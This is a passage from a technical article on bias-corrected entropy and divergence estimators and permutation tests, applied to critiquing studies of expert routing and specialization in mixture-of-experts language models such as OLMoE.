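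Bayesian estimators start from a prior, an assumption about which distributions are plausible before seeing the data, and average the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible afterward. The Wolpert-Wolf estimator uses a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a fixed number of extra events in every category. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (Archer, Park and Pillow, 2013) explains that a fixed Dirichlet prior nearly determines the entropy estimate in advance, so when data are scarce the estimate can be wrong with high confidence. For 64 experts, the Dirichlet prior that treats all distributions as equally plausible implies an entropy of 3.74 nats with a standard deviation of 0.07. A balanced router's entropy is 4.16 nats, six standard deviations higher. The Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek (NSB) estimator mixes many Dirichlet priors so that all entropy values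 are about equally plausible before seeing the data.

Here are the average results of several methods for two identical conditions, with 64 equally used experts and 200 events in each condition. The correct answer is zero.

| Method | Average JSD (nats) |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.090 |
| Miller-Madow, all 64 experts | 0.012 |
| Miller-Madow, occupied experts only | 0.018 |
| Quadratic extrapolation | −0.033 |
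| Subtracting the average shuffled value | 0.000 |
| Grassberger | −0.001 |
| Chao-Shen | −0.065 |

Chao-Shen does badly here even though it estimates each entropy better than the plug-in formula. It overestimates the entropy of a single condition by about 0.016 and underestimates that of the combined sample by about 0.049. Because these errors have opposite signs, subtracting one entropy from the other adds them together. Ince and colleagues advise testing corrections on information as well as entropy, because an error that is negligible for an entropy of 4 nats may be large for a difference of 0.05.

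### Which estimator is most accurate

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compared the plug-in estimate with Miller-Madow, Chao-Shen, Wolpert-Wolf, NSB, the jackknife and Horvitz-Thompson. The jackknife leaves out each event in turn and uses the resulting changes to estimate the bias. Horvitz-Thompson is Chao-Shen without the coverage adjustment.

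One simulation used 1,000 random distributions with K = 100 categories. Chao-Shen had the smallest average absolute bias with 10 or 100 events, the jackknife with 1,000, and Wolpert-Wolf with 10,000. Wolpert-Wolf had an advantage here because the distributions came from a Dirichlet distribution like the one it assumes. The jackknife had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, with as few as 100 events. In a second simulation, each category's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, and Chao-Shen was best up to 1,000 events. With far more events than categories, all the estimators came close to the true value, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

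In *To BEE or Not to BEE*, La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025) tested 18 estimators, including Grassberger's and the shrinkage estimator. They generated random pairs of related variables and estimated each pair's mutual information from samples of 8 to 16,384 observations. The table shows the mean squared error, in squared nats, for pairs with 256 possible combinations of values.

| Estimator | 8 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples | 4,096 samples |
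|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.124 | 0.0009 |
| Miller-Madow | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.0003 |
| Grassberger (2003 version) | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 0.0003 |
| Chao-Shen | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |
| Shrinkage | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.104 | 0.0006 |
| NSB | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.048 | 0.0011 |

Chao-Shen and a related method, Chao-Wang-Jost, stabilized with the fewest samples, and La Torre and colleagues recommend them when little is known about the distribution. But the plug-in estimate had the smallest error in the table with 8 samples, and a smaller error than NSB with 4,096. The table also averages over weak, moderate and strong relationships, while a researcher comparing two conditions that may not differ at all is mostly concerned with weak ones. The 64-expert example shows that Chao-Shen can do poorly there. The safest way to choose an estimator is to test the candidates on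 simulated data with a known difference and the same number of categories and samples as the real data.

### Nouns, adjectives and gender

Many languages assign a grammatical gender to nouns for inanimate objects. Williams and colleagues (2021) used mutual information to study whether the gender of these nouns is related to the adjectives that describe them. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with better estimators and added three languages. The table gives the mutual information as a percentage of its maximum possible value.

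| Language | Sample size | Plug-in | Miller-Madow | Wolpert-Wolf | NSB | Change from plug-in to NSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 16,856 | 20.0 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 11.4 | −43% |
| Polish | 15,525 | 30.5 | 25.5 | 34.7 | 17.1 | −44% |
| Portuguese | 7,409 | 27.6 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | −49% |
| Spanish | 21,408 | 20.5 | 16.4 | 21.0 | 10.5 | −49% |
| Arabic | 2,483 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 49.1 | 34.8 | −23% |
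| Croatian | 13,856 | 31.4 | 26.6 | 35.7 | 19.1 | −39% |
| Greek | 3,305 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 48.8 | 27.0 | −35% |

Arora and colleagues write that NSB nearly halves the effect in all languages, which is about right for Portuguese and Spanish but overstates the change for Arabic and Greek. Arabic and Greek have the smallest samples and the highest values with every estimator. They may have a stronger relationship between nouns and adjectives, but bias that NSB did not remove would produce the same pattern. Wolpert-Wolf raised the estimate in six of the seven languages, so it probably increased the error.

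With the NSB estimator, the relationship was statistically significant in five of the seven languages, including all four from the original study. The original study was therefore right that a relationship exists in those four, but the size of the relationship was probably about half the plug-in estimate.

The second replication concerned the similarity of gender systems. McCarthy and colleagues (2020) used lists of basic vocabulary in ten European languages to measure how much information a word's gender in one language gives about the gender of its counterpart in another. The correction was smaller than in the first replication. For Croatian and Slovak, the mutual information fell 15 percent, from 0.54 with the plug-in estimate to 0.46 with NSB.

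Every estimator led to the same conclusions about which languages are similar. Arora and colleagues tested each pair of languages by shuffling the data 1,000 times, and the same pairs were significant whichever estimator they used: all the Slavic pairs, all the Romance pairs, and Bulgarian with Spanish. Grouping the languages by similarity also produced the same family trees as in the original study.

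### What no correction can do

Archer and colleagues point out that no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution. This is because the average of any estimate based on n events is a polynomial in the category probabilities, while entropy, which contains logarithms, is not.

A better estimator can reduce the amount of data needed only so far. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, studied the error of the plug-in entropy estimate for the least favorable distribution. That error is small only when n is much larger than K. The best possible estimators still need n to be much larger than K/ln K. With n events, they do about as well as the plug-in estimate does with n ln n events, which is about 1,060 when n is 200.

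These results describe how the required sample grows with the number of categories, but only up to unknown constants. For 64 experts, K/ln K is about 15, but 15 events may not be enough. Jiao and colleagues also prove that Dirichlet priors do not help in general. Whether researchers add constants to the counts or use the full Bayesian estimate, they still need n to be much larger than K.

The KL divergence is harder to estimate than entropy. If both conditions use 64 experts equally, the true divergence is zero, but with 200 events per condition the plug-in estimate is infinite more than 90% of the time, because an expert in the first sample is missing from the second. Adding a constant to the counts avoids the infinity, but Bu and colleagues prove that no estimator is reliable for all pairs of distributions.

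Their argument works even with two experts. Suppose honest answers use both equally, while deceptive answers use expert A with probability one in a million or one in a billion. KL(honest‖deceptive) is 6.2 nats in the first case and 9.7 in the second. In either case, a sample of 1,000 deceptive events will almost certainly contain no use of expert A, so the data cannot show which value is right.

Reliable estimation is possible if the ratio of the two probabilities has a known upper limit. Bu and colleagues show that the higher this limit is, the larger the second sample must be. For the JSD the limit is two, because no category can be more than twice as frequent in one condition as in the midpoint.

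### Variance, negative values and tests

Removing bias can make a single estimate less precise. Bâ notes that subtracting a constant, as Miller-Madow does, leaves the variance unchanged. Extrapolation adds noise because it multiplies the full-sample value by 8/3 and combines it with noisier values from smaller samples. For two identical conditions with plenty of events per expert, it doubles the standard deviation. Extrapolation may be worthwhile when averaging many comparisons, but it can make the result of one small comparison worse.

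A corrected JSD can also be negative, although a true JSD cannot. When the conditions do not differ, a good correction centers the estimates on zero, so about half of them are negative. Researchers who average over layers, prompts or topics should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero biases the average upward. In the 64-expert example with 200 events, the standard deviation is about 0.016 nats, and replacing every negative value with zero would create a new noise floor of about 0.006 nats.

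A positive corrected value does not by itself show that the conditions differ. In the same example, subtracting the average shuffled value centers the results for identical conditions on zero, but one in twenty of these comparisons still gives 0.028 or more. A corrected JSD of 0.02 would therefore be weak evidence of a difference. Ince and colleagues recommend correcting the estimate when comparing the size of effects between experiments, but using the uncorrected plug-in value when testing whether there is an effect at all, because correction adds variance that makes real effects harder to detect.

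## Specialized experts in OLMoE: subtracting a simulated baseline

Researchers can simulate the noise floor instead of calculating it from a formula. Herbst, Wermter and Lee do this in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a study of what the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialize in. Some earlier researchers found that experts handle broad subjects such as biology or code, while others found that they respond to particular tokens or grammatical patterns. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

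Part of the study's evidence is the JSD between the distribution of tokens an expert handles and the average distribution for its layer. The categories here are groups of tokens and K is the number of groups, whereas the earlier examples compared two kinds of text and used experts as the categories.

### How the scores work

A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and uses these lists to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token. Herbst and colleagues grouped tokens with similar lists using k-means clustering, which puts each item in the cluster with the nearest center. They ran it separately with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. One of the 10 clusters contains word stems, and one of the 5,000 contains words about bees.

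They then analyzed a million tokens of text and gave each expert two scores. The input score ("routing specialization") is based on the tokens the router sends to the expert. The output score ("functional specialization") is based on the tokens the expert promotes. To find the promoted tokens, they multiplied the expert's output by the stored lists, a technique called the logit lens, and took the tokens with the highest results.

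Each score is the JSD, in bits, between the expert's cluster frequencies and the average frequencies of all experts in the layer. An expert whose frequencies match the average scores 0. The highest possible score is slightly below 1 because the average includes the expert itself. In a layer of 64, an expert that shared no clusters with the other 63 would score 0.94.

The table gives the scores of three OLMoE experts. The first promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, the second promotes terms from role-playing games, and the third receives and promotes fragments of names, especially Asian and African ones.

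| Clusters | LaTeX, input | LaTeX, output | Games, input | Games, output | Names, input | Names, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.054 | 0.146 | 0.122 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.186 | 0.091 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.102 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

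### The random expert baseline

Sampling error is largest for experts that receive few tokens. To correct for it, Herbst and colleagues consider a random expert that receives as many tokens as the real one, but with the tokens drawn according to the layer's average cluster frequencies. They use the expected JSD between such a sample and the layer average as a baseline and subtract it from the real expert's score.

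The size of this correction is easy to check. The baseline treats the layer average as known, which halves the floor for two samples of equal size:

average JSD of a random expert ≈ (K − 1)/(8n)

OLMoE sends each token to 8 of its 64 experts, so each expert receives on average 125,000 of the million tokens. With 5,000 clusters, the floor is 4,999/1,000,000 = 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. The next table gives the exact average in bits, assuming all clusters are equally common.

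| Clusters | Expert with 125,000 tokens | Expert with 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.47 |

For an average expert, the correction is small even compared with 0.065, the lowest score at 5,000 clusters. A random expert would get that score with about 16,000 tokens, and would get the LaTeX expert's output score of 0.349 with about 3,200. The correction matters much more for rarely used experts, and Herbst and colleagues note that the number of tokens per expert varies widely. With 2,000 tokens and 5,000 clusters, a random expert would score higher than any of the three real experts in the first table.

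Simulation works better than the formula here because the clusters are not equally common. Many of the 5,000 are so rare that an expert with 2,000 tokens would probably receive none from them, and the formula is unreliable for such clusters. If cluster frequencies were inversely proportional to rank, as is roughly true of words, the floor for this expert would be about 0.23 bits instead of 0.47. A simulation based on the layer's actual frequencies accounts for this unevenness.

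The baseline is slightly too high in one respect, because it draws tokens independently, while the real expert's tokens are part of the text used to compute the layer average. When an expert receives an eighth of all tokens, this overlap lowers the floor by about an eighth, or 0.001 bits in the example with 5,000 clusters.

### When the expert really is specialized

Like subtracting the average shuffled JSD, subtracting this baseline is right only if there is no real difference. If p is the expert's true frequency for a cluster and q is the layer's, the bias is approximately

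bias ≈ 1/(4n) × Σ q(1 − p)/(p + q)

where the sum covers only clusters that the expert can receive or promote. If p equals q everywhere, this gives (K − 1)/(8n) again. Clusters that the expert uses much more than the layer does add almost nothing, and clusters that it never uses add nothing at all.

Suppose all 5,000 clusters are equally common in the layer, but one expert receives tokens from only 50 of them. Its true score is 0.96 bits. With 2,000 tokens, the plug-in estimate is also about 0.96, because the expert receives an average of 40 tokens from each of its clusters. The random expert draws from all 5,000 clusters and scores 0.47. Subtracting this baseline would reduce a nearly correct estimate to 0.49.

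The baseline can also be too low, because a cluster adds more than its usual share of bias when the expert uses it less often than the layer does. The bias can be up to twice its value for an unspecialized expert. For an expert with 125,000 tokens, these errors are at most about 0.007 bits in either direction, which hardly affects the published scores. But the corrected scores of rarely used experts don't accurately estimate how specialized they are, and the correction may penalize the most specialized experts most.

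### Dependent tokens and missing p-values

The simulation assumes that the expert's tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. A text about bees repeats the same words, and the router may send many of them to the same expert. If the average expert's 125,000 tokens contained only as much information as 16,000 independent ones, chance could explain the LaTeX expert's input score of 0.065, but its output score of 0.349 would still be far above what chance would produce.

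For the output score, Herbst and colleagues take several promoted tokens from each of the expert's outputs. These tokens tend to be alike. For the LaTeX expert, for instance, many are variants of a closing bracket. The baseline is defined with one draw per token the expert processed, which means one draw per output. This is a cautious choice, because several related tokens contain at least as much information as one. If the simulation instead made a separate draw for every promoted token, the baseline could be too low by a factor of up to the number of tokens taken from each output. With three tokens per output, the baseline for an average expert would be 0.002 bits instead of 0.007, a negligible difference for scores of 0.3 or 0.4.

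Subtracting an average also gives no p-value, but researchers could get one from the simulation by counting how many random experts score at least as high as the real one. With 125,000 tokens and 5,000 clusters, 95 percent of random experts would score less than about 0.0002 bits above the average. Almost any positive corrected score would therefore be statistically significant, even if the expert were only slightly specialized. The p-value would also be valid only if tokens are independent.

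*Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* describes a simulation for two samples that does produce a p-value. The simulation combines the samples into one distribution, repeatedly draws two new samples of the original sizes from it, and counts how often the new samples differ at least as much as the real ones. This kind of simulation showed that sampling error made up about 10 percent of the measured JSD between English vocabulary in 1850, 1900 and 1950, even with around a billion words per year, though words are much finer categories than the clusters in OLMoE.

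### Comparing two halves of the same data

Splitting one condition in half and comparing the halves also gives an estimate of the floor. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this for word frequencies in four text collections for training language models. They took 8.5 billion tokens from each collection except OpenWebText, which supplied only 1.27 billion. The JSD between two halves of the same collection was 0.0002 to 0.0003 bits for the three larger samples and 0.0015 bits for OpenWebText. The JSD between different collections ranged from 0.023 to 0.056 bits, so the smallest difference between collections was about 15 times the largest floor.

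This comparison overstates the sampling error in the full samples, because each half contains only half as much text. The smallest difference was between OpenWebText and DCLM, another collection. Adjusting for the sizes of the full samples gives a floor of roughly 0.0004 bits for this pair, about a fiftieth of the difference. Among the three larger collections, even the unadjusted floors are less than a hundredth of the smallest difference.

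Kim and colleagues made a similar check for benchmarks. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. The distance was 0.03 between random halves of one group of benchmarks and 0.40 between that group and another.

The same method would work for experts. A researcher could randomly divide the documents into two halves and compare the tokens the expert receives in each. Unlike the random expert baseline, this comparison uses the expert's own distribution, so clusters it never receives tokens from add no error. Keeping each document whole means the result also reflects the dependence between tokens in a document.

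However, subtracting the JSD between the halves from the specialization score without adjustment would remove too much. Each half has n/2 tokens and both contain sampling error, so for an unspecialized expert the floor is (K − 1)/(2n), four times the floor for comparing the full sample with the layer average. With 125,000 tokens and 5,000 clusters, the two floors are about 0.03 and 0.007 bits.

### Why finer clusters give higher scores

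Herbst and colleagues base their conclusion about narrow tasks partly on how the scores change with the number of clusters. They argue that if experts specialized in broad subjects, their output scores would already be high with 10 clusters. In the late layers, the scores are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Sampling noise does not explain this increase, since the floor for an average expert rises by only 0.007 bits while the LaTeX expert's output score rises by 0.300.

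But some of the rise is expected for any expert. Dividing a cluster into smaller ones adds a term to the true JSD for differences within the original cluster. This term is never negative, so the true JSD cannot fall. The clusters in this study come from separate runs of k-means, however, so the small ones do not fit exactly inside the large ones and the score can occasionally fall. The input score of the names expert drops from 0.186 to 0.176 between 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. Subtracting too large a baseline could also contribute to this drop.

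Dividing the clusters further does not always raise the score. An expert that receives tokens from only one of ten equally common clusters, and within that cluster receives them in the same proportions as the layer does, scores 0.76 with 10 clusters and keeps that score when the clusters are divided. A steep rise therefore shows that most of an expert's preferences lie within the broad clusters.

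It does not show that these preferences amount to a task. An expert that used an arbitrary half of 5,000 equally common clusters would score 0.31. If researchers merged the clusters at random into 10 groups, its score would fall below 0.001, because the preferences within each group would nearly cancel out. Its score therefore rises more steeply with the number of clusters than the LaTeX expert's does, even though its preferences have no pattern. A possible control is to assign tokens to clusters at random while keeping the cluster sizes the same. Higher scores with the real clusters would indicate that the expert's preferences follow similarities between tokens.

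The broad clusters are also a poor test of whether an expert specializes in a broad subject. Herbst and colleagues' examples for 10, 50 and 100 clusters are word stems, three-digit numbers and fragments in capital letters. Clusters about a subject, such as economics or computers, appear only among the examples for 1,000 and 5,000. An expert that specializes in economics might process stems, whole words and numbers in the usual proportions, and would then score close to zero with 10 clusters.

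The first table points to the same problem. The LaTeX expert performs a task and the games expert deals with a narrow subject, yet both have low input scores, and their output scores rise steeply with the number of clusters. Herbst and colleagues expect this pattern from task experts, but in these two cases it does not distinguish a task from a subject.

The score is also a poor measure of how narrow a specialization is. Herbst and colleagues interpret a JSD of 0.4 as a strong bias toward a narrow set of tokens. An expert would get this score if 60 percent of its promoted tokens came from a small group that no other expert promotes, and the rest followed the layer average. But an expert with a much broader specialization would also score 0.4 if it promoted tokens only from clusters that make up 40 percent of the layer's total, in their usual proportions.

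A high output score might also come from the text in which an expert is active. Inside a LaTeX formula, several experts may promote closing brackets because a bracket is likely to come next. An expert active mostly in formulas would then differ from the layer average even if it promoted the same tokens as the other experts active there. Comparing it with the seven other experts active on each token would show whether the score comes from the expert or from the text.

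The increase in output scores toward the late layers has a similar weakness. Herbst and colleagues point out that the logit lens is less accurate in early layers, and they rely mainly on input scores there. This inaccuracy could make the output scores of early experts too low and exaggerate the increase.

### Testing the experts on new sentences

A separate experiment gives stronger evidence for the narrow roles. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert's role, using examples of text in which the expert was most active. They then selected 10 random experts in each of three OLMoE layers and had the model write 20 new test cases per expert from the description alone. Each case had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should promote. For example, in "the elephant in the room," the second "the" is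 the trigger and "room" is the target.

They calculated how much each expert's output added to the score of the target word. In most cases, the expert under test was among the eight largest contributors in its layer. A random expert would be active 12.5 percent of the time. The descriptions therefore predict where experts are active much better than chance. Because the test used new sentences, this result is unlikely to be an accident of the original sample.

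The control is less informative than it seems. When Herbst and colleagues tested the same experts on sentences written for other experts, the router left them out in 80 percent of cases. But it would leave out a random expert in 87.5 percent of cases, so the 80 percent mostly reflects how few experts are active at a time.

Herbst and colleagues describe the experiment as evidence of a causal effect, but it measures only each expert's direct contribution to the target word's score. They did not remove the expert to see whether the prediction changes. Engmann and colleagues found redundancy in OLMoE's early and middle layers, which suggests that other experts or later layers might compensate for a removed expert. A more direct test would be to remove the LaTeX expert and count how many brackets the model then fails to close.

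## Task signatures in OLMoE: what a permutation test must shuffle

Herbst and colleagues simulated their baseline from the layer's average frequencies. A permutation test instead builds the null distribution from the recorded data, by repeatedly shuffling part of it. What the researcher shuffles determines which hypothesis the test evaluates. Avinash compares OLMoE's routing on four kinds of task, but one of the study's baselines shuffles the experts' identities, which doesn't test whether the tasks differ.

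Avinash used 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and had the model generate 32 tokens for each. A prompt's "routing signature" is the list of expert frequencies in all 16 layers, or 1,024 numbers. To compare two prompts, Avinash calculated the cosine similarity of their frequencies in each layer and averaged over the layers:

cos(P, Q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / √(Σ pᵢ² × Σ qᵢ²)

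The cosine similarity is 1 for identical frequencies and 0 for prompts that share no experts. For the three-expert example of honest and deceptive answers, it is 0.91. In OLMoE, it averaged 0.84 between prompts from the same category and 0.62 between prompts from different categories. A logistic regression classifier trained on the signatures correctly identified the category of 92.5 percent of prompts it had not been trained on, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

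### Two baselines that ignore the categories

The permutation baseline shuffles expert identities within each layer. The shuffle must differ between prompts or tokens, so that expert 5 in one prompt no longer corresponds to expert 5 in another. Using the same shuffle for every prompt would leave the cosine similarities between prompts unchanged, because cosine similarity does not depend on the order of the experts. Shuffling them differently usually lowers the similarity between prompts, whether or not their categories differ.

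Suppose every prompt, whatever its category, uses the same 32 experts equally often and never uses the other 32. Any two prompts then have a similarity of 1. After a separate shuffle for each prompt, the average similarity is 0.5. The real similarity is far above this baseline even though the categories are identical, because the comparison tests whether prompts tend to favor the same experts, regardless of category.

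The second baseline simulates a router that selects experts at random, all with equal probability. For prompts with T tokens each, the similarity between two such signatures is about

T / (T + K/k − 1)

With 32 tokens and 8 of 64 experts per token, this gives 0.82. Avinash reports that the simulated baseline lies between the two real averages, which agrees with the formula. Prompts from different categories are less similar than random routing would make them, so they must concentrate on partly different experts. But the similarity would also fall below the baseline if every prompt concentrated on its own set of experts, regardless of category. Only the gap between the two averages, 0.84 and 0.62, is evidence about the categories, and neither baseline shows how large a gap chance could produce.

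### Shuffling the category labels

If category has no effect on routing, the labels "code" and "story" are arbitrary, and any other assignment of labels to prompts would have been equally likely to produce the observed gap. This gives a direct test:

1. Calculate each prompt's signature from all its tokens, and keep it unchanged from then on.
2. Subtract the average similarity across categories from the average within categories. Here the gap is 0.8435 − 0.6225 = 0.221.
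3. Reassign the 80 labels at random, keeping 20 prompts in each category, and calculate the gap again.
4. Repeat step 3 B times, and count the number of times, b, that the gap is at least as large as the original one.
5. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The similarities themselves need to be calculated only once, because a shuffle only changes which of them count as within a category.

The ones added in step 5 count the original labeling as one of the possible labelings. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving them out produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles, b/B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. If there is no difference, b is equally likely to take any of the 21 values from 0 to 20, so this happens 2/21 = 9.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The ratio b/B can also be exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can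 raise a p-value of zero. In the paper's example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each would produce about 30 zeros even if no gene differed.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula in step 5 is exact if the shuffles are all different and exclude the original arrangement. Random shuffles may repeat, which makes the formula slightly conservative when few arrangements exist. There are about 10⁴⁴ ways to divide 80 prompts into four groups of 20, so repeats do not matter here.

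Avinash reports no p-value, but the published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate one. They imply a standard deviation of about 0.18 over all pairs of prompts. Under shuffling, the gap would average zero and have a standard deviation of roughly 0.18 × √(1/760 + 1/2,400) = 0.007, where 760 and 2,400 are the numbers of pairs within and across categories. The observed gap is about 30 times this standard deviation. With 9,999 shuffles, the test would almost certainly give its smallest possible p-value, 0.0001.

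The classifier's accuracy also shows that sampling noise does not explain the difference between these four sets of prompts. Avinash trained the classifier on 64 prompts and tested it on the other 16, five times, so that every prompt was in one test set. Its accuracy of 92.5 percent means it made six errors in total, and the reported standard deviation implies no more than three in any test set. A classifier without information about the categories would get 13 or more of 16 right only about once in 100,000 attempts.

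### Exchangeability and paired prompts

A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled items are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that rearranging them does not change their joint probability distribution (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). Exchangeable items can be dependent, as long as they are all related in the same way. For example, chat models usually receive each prompt inside a fixed template. The template may make all the signatures more alike, but it affects every prompt in the same way, so the labels can still be shuffled.

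If the 20 code prompts were instead minor variations on four requests, prompts from the same request would resemble each other more than they resembled the others. Shuffling them separately would treat four independent items as 20. The researcher should keep each group of variations together and shuffle the groups' labels. *Multi-level block permutation* calls this whole-block exchangeability, as opposed to within-block exchangeability, where items are shuffled only within their own group.

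Other differences between the categories can also break exchangeability. Winkler and colleagues give the example of comparing men and women who differ in age. If age affects the measurement, the data are not exchangeable even when sex has no effect. If the story prompts are longer than the factual ones, the label shuffle can detect an effect of length. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length would remove most of this problem, if every length group contains prompts from more than one category.

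Paired prompts, in which a researcher writes each request in two versions that differ only in the behavior of interest, require the within-block method. If the behavior has no effect on routing, the two labels in a pair are interchangeable. The researcher therefore swaps the labels within each pair with probability one half, then recalculates the difference between the conditions. For a measure such as entropy, where each pair gives one difference, a swap reverses the sign of that difference.

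Shuffling freely across pairs would sometimes put both versions of a request in the same condition, which never happens in the real data. Differences between topics would then widen the null distribution and could hide a real effect.

With m pairs there are 2ᵐ possible arrangements, which limits how low the p-value can go in a small experiment. Swapping every pair at once leaves the JSD unchanged, because the JSD does not depend on which condition comes first. Its smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/2ᵐ. This is 0.031 for six pairs but 0.063 for five, so an experiment with five pairs cannot reach significance at the 5 percent level, however large the difference.

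### Why 3,160 pairs are not 3,160 observations

Avinash describes the gap as significant and gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.44, calculated by treating each pair of prompts as an observation. But the unit of analysis is the prompt. The 80 prompts form 3,160 pairs, and each prompt belongs to 79 of them, so one unusual prompt affects 79 similarities.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare brain responses to many stimuli, two at a time. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of sighted and blind people, points out that each response is used in more than one similarity. The researchers therefore shuffled the item labels 10,000 times instead of treating the pairs as independent. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* describes the same procedure with 1,000 shuffles of the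 locations on a screen.

A t-test that treated Avinash's pairs as independent would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is far too small. Only about 10⁴⁴ divisions of the prompts exist, and the original is one of them, so a permutation test that shuffles prompts can't give a p-value below about 10⁻⁴⁴.

The effect size is a poor measure of how certain the difference is. An experiment with only two code prompts and two stories has two pairs within categories and four across, and d could easily be 1.44 or more. But there are only three ways to divide four prompts into two pairs, so the p-value cannot be below 1/3.

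Even a careful design can shuffle the wrong unit. Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (*Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, 2026) trained classifiers to recognize brain diseases from images of tissue near the diseased area. They had 245 slides from 186 patients and kept each patient's slides together when dividing the data into training and test sets. To compute the p-value, they held the classifier's predictions fixed and shuffled the true labels within each test set, which avoids retraining the classifier for every shuffle. But they describe shuffling labels by slide, and two slides from one patient are not independent. They also shuffled each test set separately, although the same patient could appear in several. Both choices can make the null distribution too narrow and the p-values too small.

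### Neighboring tokens use the same experts

Counting tokens as independent would be a larger mistake than counting pairs, because the router tends to send tokens from one prompt to the same experts. If any two tokens in a prompt have a correlation of ρ in their use of an expert, the variance of the expert's frequency over T tokens grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (T − 1)ρ

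The 1 is the variance that independent tokens would have, and each token adds a covariance with the T − 1 others.

In the earlier case of 64 experts and 200 events per condition, if the events come from 10 prompts with 20 tokens each and one expert per token, a within-prompt correlation of just 0.1 gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 200 tokens then contain only as much information as 69 independent ones, and the noise floor rises from 0.079 to about 0.23 nats.

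Shuffling the labels of individual tokens would destroy this correlation and produce the null distribution for independent tokens, which has an average of about 0.09 nats and a 95th percentile of about 0.12. Two identical conditions have an average JSD of 0.23, so the test would nearly always give a "significant" result. Shuffling whole prompts keeps the correlated tokens together, which avoids the error without an estimate of ρ.

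Longer answers are a poor substitute for more prompts. With 10 prompts and ρ = 0.1, increasing the answers from 20 to 200 tokens raises the equivalent number of independent tokens only from 69 to 96, and no answer length can raise it above 100. Doubling the number of prompts while keeping the answers at 20 tokens raises it to 138.

Measurements of expert use suggest that 0.1 is not an exaggeration. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, recorded the share of experts that nearby tokens have in common, because this overlap makes it cheaper to process several tokens at once. They also calculated the overlap expected if tokens were independent but some experts were more popular than others. The two numbers give an average correlation:

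ρ = (observed overlap − independent overlap) / (1 − independent overlap)

The numerator is proportional to the covariance between two tokens' use of an expert, summed over the experts, and the denominator is proportional to the variance.

| Model | Observed overlap, adjacent tokens | Independent overlap | Correlation, adjacent tokens | Correlation, four tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-57B | 20.4% | 14.0% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
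| Mixtral-8x7B | 35.5% | 25.3% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29.6% | 4.0% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.1% | 11.9% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.7% | 9.8% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.0% | 3.6% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The correlation between tokens falls with distance, so a single ρ is only an approximation. The design effect is then 1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/T)ρⱼ, where ρⱼ is the correlation between tokens j positions apart. For Qwen3-30B with T = 32 tokens, the first four distances give a design effect of 3.0, and positive correlations at greater distances would raise it. Part of this correlation may come from differences between tasks, which are the signal in a comparison of tasks, so the correlation among tokens within one category is probably lower.

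Ranjan and colleagues did not measure OLMoE, but *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well one fixed set of experts could serve 16 consecutive tokens in each of 20 models. It placed OLMoE in the most consistent of four groups. OLMoE's expert choices are therefore probably correlated over much of a 32-token answer.

The correlation also varies with depth. In Qwen3-30B it is below 0.01 in the first layer and about 0.36 in the middle layers. With the same number of tokens in every layer, the noise floor of a pooled JSD would therefore be higher in the middle layers, which could be mistaken for a stronger task effect.

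### Short prompts have noisier signatures

Avinash describes the similarity measure as robust to differences in prompt length, because each signature is divided by its total number of events. This puts short and long prompts on the same scale but leaves more sampling error in the short ones. If tokens are independent and experts are used equally, each expert's share averages 1.56 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.73 percentage points for a 32-token prompt and 0.37 for a 128-token prompt.

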